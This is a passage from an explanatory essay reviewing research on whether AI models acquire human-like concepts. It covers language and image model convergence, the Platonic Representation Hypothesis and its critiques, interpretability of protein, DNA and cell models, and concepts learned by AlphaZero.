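A model may also have learned more than its ratings show. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings. On a separate set of English words, the correlation between its similarity map and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation to 0.58, and training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also brought the model's movement ratings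 closer to human ones.

A few thousand ratings could hardly teach a model how so many other words relate to the body. It seems more likely that the model already had much of the information and the extra training taught it to use that information in its ratings. If so, the poor initial match is due more to how little weight ordinary training gives such facts than to their absence from text. But GPT-4o-mini had also learned from images, so some of the information may not have come from text.

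### What comes to mind

People's concepts differ in what comes to mind first as well as in what they contain. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list properties or situations they associated with 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four kinds: perception and action, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and word associations. They also checked whether models used each kind of answer for the same nouns as people did.

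The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave too many word associations and too few feelings. The human answers came from a German study, and the models saw English translations, but a second experiment based on a different study gave a similar result. Larger models did no better. When the same models rated words directly on 14 dimensions, such as emotion and colour, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with a human limit of about 0.89. On this task, larger models came closer to the human ratings.

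Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn that researchers may overlook factors that prevent a model from showing an ability it has. The difference between listing and rating could be an example. In any case, omission from text is a poor explanation, because people often write about their feelings. What people write about justice may differ from what they think of when a psychologist says the word. The corpus reflects what is salient to people writing for readers, which need not be what is salient to someone who is simply thinking.

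### Tigers, aeroplanes and mosquitoes

Some human concepts also distinguish the features that make something the kind of thing it is from those it merely happens to have. Aeroplanes have wings and aeroplanes carry passengers, but only having wings seems to be part of being an aeroplane. Both statements are generics, which describe a kind without specifying how many of its members they apply to, and their grammar doesn't mark the difference. Some psychologists have therefore argued that people can't learn this distinction from associations alone.

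Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, had 84 people rate 208 generics on a scale from −3 (false) to +3 (true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9 and fell only to 2.6 when the sentence began "Because they are airplanes". "Airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6. Six older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, showed almost no sign of this difference between the two kinds of statement once the team took into account how common each property is. GPT-3.5 barely showed it, and GPT-4 showed it clearly.

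The team measured the older models by the distance between embeddings but asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings, so only GPT-3.5 can be fairly compared with GPT-4. They call the result proof in principle that a learner can acquire the distinction from language alone. That claim is too strong, because GPT-4 had also learned from images and human feedback, but the result does show that a network can learn something people rarely state explicitly.

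Newer models confirm part of this. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested twelve models against a formula that an earlier study had fitted to human ratings:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable a generic statement is, from −3 to +3. P is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to that kind, from −3 to +3. If P is 10 and C is 2.5, as they might be for "Mosquitoes carry malaria", A is about 1.2 and people mildly accept the statement. If P is still 10 but C is −1, A is about −2.5 and people reject it.

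Models combined the two factors in much the same way, though less clearly. Like people, they favoured properties that are characteristic of a kind. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are. According to several accounts of human judgment, people accept a statement on less evidence when the property it describes is striking or dangerous. Such properties made almost no difference to what the models accepted, although every model could recognize which properties were striking.

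The models gave danger almost no weight. If they simply inherited human interests, we might expect them to give it too much, because people write far more about plane crashes than their frequency warrants. The models gave the most weight to whether a statement was factually true. All twelve had received further training after next-token prediction, which may have led them to prioritize accuracy. The effect of danger on people's judgments may also be modest, since Abassy and colleagues cite a finding that it matters only for properties that are neither very rare nor very common.

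### Categories that come with the language

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, give a reason to expect models to have human-like concepts: a vocabulary stores abstractions that earlier generations worked out, and these are much easier to learn than to invent. Few people could come up with number words on their own, but nearly everyone can learn them. People who lack them struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even when everyone around them can count. In their view, a system that learns to predict language well will pick up the same abstractions and so learn "the world through human eyes".

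Their evidence that language affects thought comes mostly from people. Experiments show that categories are easier to learn when they have names. Some people who have lost language after a stroke find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, because this requires attending to one property and ignoring the rest.

The argument helps explain why small, old models agree with people about broad categories. If the vocabulary already includes "bird" and "furniture", a model only has to learn how people use those words to group things as people do. We should also expect models to do less well where the vocabulary is coarse, as it is for textures and movements.

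Lupyan and colleagues caution against assuming that words simply label divisions that already exist in nature. But their best example, number, doesn't show that people's goals determine where the divisions fall. Groups of seven things existed before anyone had a word for seven. Number words made an existing distinction easier to notice and pass on, which supports the weaker claim that human interests select among distinctions already available. Lupyan and colleagues also predict that AI systems trained without language would match other animals but would struggle with abilities such as analogy and understanding other minds. If such systems developed human-like abstractions, that would count against their view.

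### Whose concepts?

*Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, objects that the standard tests for comparing models with people come from narrow, typically Western populations, although culture affects both how people think and what they think about. It argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on text from all over the world to resemble any one group, and that small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers.

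Speakers of different languages can group the same things differently. According to *Categorization in the Wild* (2019), American English speakers prefer to group a squirrel with a mouse, because both are the same kind of thing, while Chinese speakers tend to group it with a tree, because the two go together. A model that sorts animals with animals would look more human-like when compared with the American English speakers than with the Chinese speakers.

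Some researchers think models switch between such styles when they switch languages. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that OpenAI's GPT answered more holistically in Chinese, with more attention to context and relationships, and more analytically in English. MIT Sloan reports that Baidu's ERNIE did the same and that the team collected 100 answers to each measure in each language. But Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding.

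A later test, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), had mixed results. Models put more objects into landscapes when prompted in Chinese than in English (10.7 on average, against 8.9), as research on East Asian attention to background would suggest. But when they described scenes, they included more objects when prompted in English (10.9 against 10.1). In the categorization task, which bears most directly on concepts, the expected cultural pattern did not hold. The paper suggests that models store the relations between the terms being categorized in a form that all their languages share. If so, a model's concepts would blend those of many groups, with more weight on the groups that write the most.

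Models also seem to narrow human variety. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category, such as a precious stone. In 92% of cases, at least one person in an earlier study had given the same answer, but the models tended to choose the most common answer more often than people did. The people in that study were American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models understate how much societies differ in what behaviour they consider acceptable. Asking in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of this shortfall, depending on the model, which suggests that models have learned more about cultural differences than their English answers reflect.

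It isn't clear which concepts vary most between languages. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compared the relations among 196 word meanings in 81 languages, as two multilingual models represent them. In both models, social and cultural words matched better across languages than words for nature and motion, even though rivers and rain are much the same everywhere. But the matches were very weak for every kind of word. In one model, the dissimilarity was 0.92 for social and cultural words and 0.98 for nature and motion, where 1 would normally mean no correlation. Both models are several years old, and weak representations of the less common languages could account for much of this.

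Brain recordings point to more overlap between models' concepts and human ones. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that formulas linking models' embeddings to brain activity in speakers of one language also worked for speakers of other languages, though less well when the languages came from more distant families. Most of the languages were Indo-European, so their speakers may share more history and topics of conversation than two random groups of people would.

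## Do text and image models agree because they share a world or because they share human authors?

If a model trained only on pictures groups things as a language model does, the agreement can't come from a shared vocabulary. It may come from the world that both models learn about. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training methods and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, text and images both reflect the same world, so a network that gets better at modelling either one also gets closer to modelling the world.

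"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. But all three reasons would apply equally to networks trained only on stories about Middle-earth. They explain why networks might become alike, but they don't show that the networks are converging on a representation of the real world.

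Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that models trained on the same data could become alike just by learning its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, is more convincing, provided that the two kinds don't have the same quirks.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two models' embeddings can't be compared number by number, because the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth number in the other. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They take items that exist both as a picture and as a caption, and give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they list the k items that each model places nearest to it. The item's score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, and the overall score is the average:

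overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_text(i) ∩ N_image(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items and N(i) is the list of neighbours of item i. In this invented example, k is 2:

| Item | Nearest by caption | Nearest by picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | bus, van | van, bus | 1 |
| Dog | cat, wolf | wolf, fox | 0.5 |
| Jellyfish | octopus, shark | parachute, lampshade | 0 |

The overlap for these three items is 0.5. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and in what order they come.

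Huh and colleagues compared language and image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of image models. Overlap was higher for CLIP, which had learned from captions, but the trend also held for image models that had not. The scores reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.01. The team leaves open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

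They also offer a mathematical argument about an idealized world. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur close together from things that don't. For these networks, the similarity between a and b approaches

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

plus a constant. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produced the same ones, these probabilities would be identical in pictures and text. Both networks would then learn the same similarities.

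Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only if no information is lost. Human writing does lose information, as the banana example showed. In line with this, they found that more detailed captions increased the overlap between text and image models.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Both models might match a picture of a car with the same other car because the collection contains few cars. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items to choose from, the overlap between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest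 neighbour.

We should expect some decline, because with millions of candidates a tiny difference between two models can change the whole list. But two image models or two language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours when the team compared them in the same way. The measure can therefore detect detailed agreement in a large collection.

The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew when the team always counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, or about 10 out of 1,024 and 150,000 out of 15 million. Both models put cars with cars, but the image model's closest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption naming the same make. In a collection of a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did agree more on the nearest 1%.

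Captions seldom mention the angle of a car, so the human filter could explain the missing detail. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs and captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini. Agreement between text and image models rose with caption length, then levelled off between 100 and 250 words. It reached 51% to 58% of the agreement between image models on a measure that compares how models rank all pairs of pictures by similarity, and 83% to 92% on a measure dominated by the broadest contrasts.

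The team concludes that the two kinds of model organize detail differently, even when both have access to it. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal has its own *Umwelt*, or perceptual world, such as a bat's world of echoes.

This conclusion may be right, but long captions don't remove the human filter. Gemini learned to describe pictures largely from people, who leave out much the same things even when they write at length. One of the team's results also complicates the claim that the disagreement is mainly about detail. Within single ImageNet categories, agreement between text and image models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between image models, a higher share than across the whole collection.

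### What is left after calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also point out, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that many measures of similarity give higher scores to models that use more numbers for each item, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so models with more layers are more likely to get a high score by luck. Larger models tend to have more layers and use more numbers for each item, so they can appear to converge when they aren't converging.

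To correct for this, the team shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and measures the similarity again. They repeat this many times and take as a threshold, τ, the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. If the observed score is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, for example, the calibrated score is 0.20.

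Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, a common measure of global similarity, which compares the relations among all the items at once, correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in similarity with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are coming to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things.

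Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues largely describe the same result, though the first group calls the agreement that survives local and the second calls it coarse. Koepke and colleagues point out that the ten nearest of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, which in a large collection is a very broad neighbourhood. "Local" fairly describes the measure, but it doesn't imply that the models agree about fine distinctions.

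*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global is misleading. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest to each other, while the usual global measures also depend on how similar they are. The team therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items (a minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap also remained after calibration and generally rose with model size.

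They then gave each match less weight the more the two models disagreed about how far apart the items were. When a 10% disagreement cut a match's weight by about three-fifths, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. Stricter penalties also weakened the trend with model size. So the models agree much more about which items are related than about how closely they are related, both locally and globally.

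The tree is less independent of neighbour overlap than this suggests. The link from an item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the shortest tree, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. This may be one reason the two measures had a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues also used only the original 1,024 items, so their result doesn't answer the objection from larger collections.

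All three re-examinations still find some real agreement about broad categories. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) similarly found that combining several examples of the same concept increased the agreement between image models and language models, as we would expect if the models agree more about dogs in general than about the details of any particular dog.

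### Pictures also have authors

In *An Ontology of Representations*, Margot Stakenborg (2026) accepts that models are converging but denies that this shows they are discovering the structure of reality. People photograph what they find worth photographing, frame it according to human conventions, and write about what interests them. Image models and language models therefore both learn from samples of human attention. Stakenborg argues that if both have a concept of a car, that concept is what people's ways of photographing and describing cars have in common.

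Quanta Magazine's example of comparing a dog with a cat and a wolf shows how this could work. People photograph dogs and cats on the same sofas and write about both as pets. A text model and an image model might therefore both place dogs nearer to cats than to wolves, although dogs are much more closely related to wolves. Their agreement would reflect the place of dogs in human life.

The choice of test items may increase the agreement further. Alexei Efros, who co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave* and has advised three of the four members of the MIT team, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain similar information by design. Everyday speech is much less closely tied to what is in view. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about 16% of utterances in recordings from cameras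 worn by young children referred to something visible at the time.

Stakenborg attributes the convergence to the physical scale of the things the data describe, the data's origin in human culture, and biases that neural networks share, such as a preference for simple solutions. Stakenborg predicts that a model trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics, the large-scale structure of the universe or the folding of proteins might develop concepts that don't correspond to everyday objects.

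Only one of these causes, the origin of the data, involves human authors. People share their physical scale with crows, and a crow that sorted the world into trees, cars and other birds would not be copying human interests. If a model of galaxies lacked a concept of a dog, that would also be poor evidence against natural concepts, since its data contains no dogs. It would be better to test whether models trained on different records of the same things divide them up differently.

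The networks do share biases, but those biases alone can't explain the match between pictures and captions. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.86 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but those models were all processing the same text. Similar architecture doesn't determine which caption belongs to which picture, and Gröger and colleagues' shuffling removes any similarity that doesn't depend on the correct pairing, so something in the data must connect the two.

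Experiments suggest that both training data and task affect how similar two models' representations become. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models while controlling how much their training data overlapped. More overlap generally made the models more alike. In another experiment, both models saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but learned to label different properties, such as shape in one model and digit in the other. The more properties both models learned to label, the more similar their representations became. But each pair learned from a single kind of data, so the experiments don't show how much of the agreement between text and image models comes from shared human choices.

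### What the photographer did not choose

The best reply to Stakenborg is that a camera records many things nobody chose to record. Someone who photographs the church on the Place Saint-Sulpice will probably also record pigeons, parked cars and the weather. A photograph goes through the stages of noticing and keeping but not wording, and it goes only partly through mentioning, because the photographer can't leave out everything dull within the frame. A visible bag, for example, stays in the picture even though captions seldom mention it.

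DINOv2 is one of the image models that learn without captions or category labels, and it still agrees with language models about broad categories. Nothing in its training indicated that people have one word for robins and penguins, so if it groups them together, it must be because of how they look in photographs. This is good evidence that many of the distinctions people make with words are also visible in how things look, and it counts against the idea that the agreement comes only from a shared vocabulary.

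Human selection may still have shaped the agreement between text and image models. People choose which animals to photograph, from what distance and against what background, and they usually put the subject in the middle. These choices make it easier to learn what the subjects are. Cameras add another human influence, which individual photographers don't choose. As Stakenborg notes, cameras capture the narrow range of light that people can see, so they miss the ultraviolet patterns on flowers. Huh and colleagues found that patterns of co-occurrence in both images and text roughly reproduce the layout of colours that people perceive. The match is striking, but engineers designed colour cameras to suit human eyes.

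A commenter on the essay argues that shared data can't be the whole explanation. They report that their model lost 95% of its signal when they shuffled the order of its training data, and that the same method found structure in both text and gene expression. The first result shows that the model used the order, but in a novel the author chooses the order. The second shows that one method can be useful in two fields, not that it finds the same concepts in both.

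Measures of agreement may be unable to settle this question, even in principle. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a mental state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light, what makes it represent dogs and not "dogs or badly lit horses"? Similarly, a pattern of activity in an image model might represent buses or the kind of picture people take of buses. Both would produce the same neighbours on a test made of people's photographs. Landau and Keren suggest examining what the rest of the model uses the pattern for. This would help to establish what the pattern represents, but training only on people's photographs may not have required the model to separate the two.

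### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The state of the world, w, and human interests, g, both influence text and photographs, so either could make text and image models agree. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to weaken the influence of g on the photographs without changing the influence of w.

Researchers could train two image models in the same way on the same number of uncaptioned pictures. One would learn from photographs that people took and kept, the other from pictures taken by cameras pointed in random directions at random times and places. They would then compare both models with the same language model, using new pictures from each source and detailed descriptions of them. If agreement on broad categories was about the same for both, photographers' choices could not be the main explanation. If agreement was much lower for the model trained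 on random pictures, those choices would probably matter, as long as the random pictures showed a similar variety of things clearly enough to learn from.

Frank and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They used image models trained by the same method on either about 1.7 billion selected internet pictures or video that the children's head cameras recorded without anyone framing the shots. Both kinds of model captured enough to sort photographs of everyday objects into categories almost perfectly. This suggests that a model can learn to distinguish such categories without a photographer to pick out the objects.

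The difference appeared when the team used the image models and the speech recorded with the video to learn what words refer to. With the best internet-trained model, the system chose the right picture out of four 81.6% of the time. With models trained on the children's video, it did far worse, though still better than guessing. The internet-trained models still did better when the test pictures came from the children's cameras. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *EgoBabyVLM* that current methods for learning from pictures and language together depend on closely matched, curated data.

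The internet pictures were also more numerous and more varied, and either could explain why they were more useful, so the whole difference can't be attributed to human selection. The same difficulty affects *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), which studied a model trained on video from a single infant. The model's simple visual features resembled those of models trained on internet pictures, but its deeper layers differed. The paper attributes this to a lack of varied high-level concepts in the video.

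Human interests also shape what head cameras record, because children turn towards what attracts them and adults choose what is in the room. Frank and colleagues didn't measure neighbour overlap with a language model, so their near-perfect sorting shows that the information was present, but not that the image models would group objects as a language model does.

Even randomly placed cameras would record many things that people made for their own purposes. Buses, for example, look alike partly because transport companies order them in batches. Researchers could allow for this by measuring agreement separately for manufactured objects and for natural things such as trees, clouds and wild animals.

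## What do models learn from data that people did not write?

Some models learn from data that nobody wrote, such as proteins, genomes, planetary orbits and games that a program plays against itself. These all yield long sequences of symbols or numbers, and developers can train much the same kinds of network on them as on text. This nearly removes the writer's interest, g, from the formula for the human filter while leaving the learner unchanged. These models should lack human concepts if such concepts come only from what writers put into the corpus, but should learn them anyway if the concepts are natural.

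Comparing models trained on human writing with models trained on other data doesn't isolate the effect of human authorship, because the subject matter changes too. For example, we wouldn't expect a model of proteins to have a concept of money. People also influence data they didn't write, in ways that vary by case.

| Training data | Did people choose the words? | Did people choose the scenes or measurements? | Did people set a goal beyond prediction? |
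|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and DNA sequences | No | Partly, by choosing what to sequence | No |
| Gene activity in single cells | No | Yes, by choosing which cells to measure | No |
| A chess program's games against itself | No | No, but people invented chess | Yes, winning |
| Video from infants' head cameras | No | Partly, by arranging the rooms | No |
| Simulated orbits | No | Yes | No |
| Text written by language models | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
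| Reinforcement learning of language models | Yes, in earlier training | Yes, by choosing the tasks | Yes |

### Proteins and biologists' categories

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. ESM-2, a model from Meta, learns by filling in missing letters in millions of natural sequences. The order of the letters comes from evolution, which tends to eliminate chains that don't work, so the surviving ones contain evidence about what a working protein needs.

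Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, compared what a small version of ESM-2 had learned with biologists' own categories. Single neurons are hard to interpret, because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. The pair therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a long list of features:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

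Here x is the model's activity at one amino acid, b is a constant, and d_i is the direction in the model's internal space for feature i. Feature i has strength f_i(x), which is zero for most features at any given amino acid. In each of the model's six layers, this method represented the activity of 320 neurons with 10,240 features.

They then checked the features against Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark the known parts of proteins, such as the sites that bind other molecules. The model's training data contained only sequences, without these annotations. For each feature and each of 433 categories, they calculated

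F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that fall inside the category. Recall is the share of the category's regions in which the feature is active at least once. A feature matched a category if it scored above 0.5. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a category, compared with at most 46 of the original neurons. The features covered up to 143 of the 433 categories.

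When the pair shuffled the model's internal numbers and repeated the procedure, no feature matched any of these categories, although hundreds still responded to a single kind of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, and the autoencoder could not have produced them from the letters alone. This is good evidence that a network can learn categories such as "zinc finger" (a small fold that a zinc atom holds together) without reading any text about biology.

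But a match doesn't mean that the model's feature and the biologists' category include the same things. One feature is active at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It finds every such region in the test set, so its recall is 1.0. If recall were the share of the regions' amino acids where the feature is active, it would be 0.011. Simon and Zou's rule is reasonable, since the feature is clearly related to these regions, but it allows large differences between the feature and the category.

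Some of what these models learn is also easier to compare with physical facts than with human categories. A protein chain folds up, so amino acids far apart in the string can end up side by side, and which ones do so doesn't depend on what biologists find interesting. The review *From conservation scores to language models* describes an analysis of attention, the mechanism by which these networks relate one position to another. In some parts of the network, up to 63% of the strongest links joined amino acids close together in the folded protein, compared with the 1.3% expected by chance. The review cautions that this correlation doesn't show that the model relies on the fold for its predictions.

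### Genomes and cells

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from every branch of life to predict the next letter. Some of the model's features are associated with the boundaries between exons and introns (the stretches of a gene that cells keep and cut out, respectively, when they make a protein), sites where regulatory proteins attach, and structural elements of proteins. The exon and intron features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

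Another Evo 2 feature is active just after mutations that ruin a gene, such as one that ends the protein too early. Natural selection removes most of these mutations, so they are rare in real genomes. As with sentences about laptops buying teachers, something's absence from the data can be informative when there is a reason for it.

The developers still filtered the data by leaving out viruses that infect people, for safety. The model does essentially no better than chance at completing those viruses' proteins. People intervened only at the last stage of the filter, choosing what to keep, and that was enough to create a gap in what the model learned.

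*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two models, Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on measurements of gene activity in at least 30 million cells. For every feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and compared them with the groups of genes in five biological databases. An overlap counted as a match if it was larger than chance would be likely to produce.

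| Model | Features | Matched a known category | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, best layer | 10,240 | 25% | 75% |
| Geneformer, all layers | 82,525 | 52% | 48% |
| scGPT, all layers | 24,527 | 31% | 69% |

The percentages for proteins and cells aren't comparable because the two studies defined a match differently. Fewer than 20% of features across all layers of ESM-2 matched a Swiss-Prot category.

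Kendiukhov also tested whether the models had learned which genes control which. They had learned very little about this kind of cause and effect, though they had learned a good deal about which genes belong together. The test used data from experiments that suppressed transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes up or down, one at a time. Only 3 of 48 factors produced a response in the model's features specific to the genes they control. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised this to 5 of 48.

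### Features that nobody has named

Features that match no catalogued concept are not necessarily alien, because the catalogue may be incomplete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex organisms had only about 350 entries as of 2025, because finding each pattern takes laborious experiments. In *InterPLM*, one feature was strongly active in a protein that lacked the expected label, and a second database confirmed that the label should have been there.

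Features can also reflect ancestry. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that protein models combine generic features with features specific to one family of related proteins. A family-specific feature may reflect only a resemblance among those proteins, rather than anything a biologist would call a function.

The larger difficulty is that researchers can name only what they recognize. The Evo 2 team started from a list of concepts that a DNA model should have learned. To find features for protein-coding DNA, the procedure in the blog post *contrastive feature search* averages each feature's values over coding stretches, subtracts its average over non-coding stretches, and keeps the ten or so features with the largest difference. This works well for finding a known concept, but it can't show how many of the model's 32,768 features match no human concept, because it never examines those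 features. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* also starts from human annotations. In 42 of its 55 evaluations, Evo 2's features captured the concept better than the model's raw activity did.

Even a named feature may not quite match its name. The Evo 2 team associated one feature with prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. It also responds to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence, and even to scrambled versions of those pieces. When *LAMBDA* tested the feature as a prophage detector, it worked cleanly in some genomes, but in others its signal was noisy or appeared in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The feature may be an imperfect concept of a prophage, or a good concept of something slightly different that biologists have had no reason to name.

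Simon and Zou also worked in the opposite direction, from features to names. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, the database entries for proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, and asked it to describe the feature. They then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the same feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and features that matched a Swiss-Prot category did only slightly better than the rest. Many unmatched features therefore follow a pattern that words can express. But Claude was trained on human text and worked from experts' notes on each protein. A pattern that matched nothing in those notes would probably have received a poor description and a low score.

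Human experts have the same limitation. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* notes that interpreting a feature still depends heavily on manual analysis by specialists. So the share of matched features measures overlap with current biological knowledge. It doesn't measure how much of the remainder is noise, undiscovered biology or a different way of categorizing things.

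### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose to study it in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* because of the worry behind the filter argument, that training on human data might be the only reason other networks had learned concepts people understand.

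The team took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of each of a long list of chess concepts in every position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as the safety of the king, came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers wrote its rules for judging a position by hand. The team then fitted a linear formula to predict each concept from AlphaZero's internal activity, and scored it by

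r² = 1 − (squared error of the formula) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, a formula using its internal activity predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. The formula also predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. For many concepts, predictions from the internal activity were better than predictions from the raw board, so the network must have computed something relevant to those concepts. The concepts emerged in much the same way when the team trained AlphaZero a second time.

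Several concepts about pawns were hard to predict from AlphaZero's network, such as how many of them stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The formula is biased towards concepts that can be predicted from a few of the network's numbers, so it may have missed some that are spread across many. It may also have detected something that merely correlates with a concept in human games. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also looked only for concepts that people had already defined, so the study can show that AlphaZero has human concepts, but not how many other concepts it has.

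Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the others. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The team took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, and searched for a direction v in the network's activity that separated them at every step:

make v as sparse as possible, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

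where z⁺ is the activity for a position in the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity for the corresponding position in a rejected one. They kept a direction only if they could use examples of it to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to choose better moves, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped another 27.1% that were no easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

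Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Everyone improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was just one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The study is therefore only suggestive evidence that people can learn these concepts.

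The content of the concepts matters more here. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, so that the opponent would push a pawn to drive it away, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the enemy king slightly weaker, so in one line of play it became worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. In other puzzles, AlphaZero left its own king less protected than people usually would, in exchange for space and active pieces.

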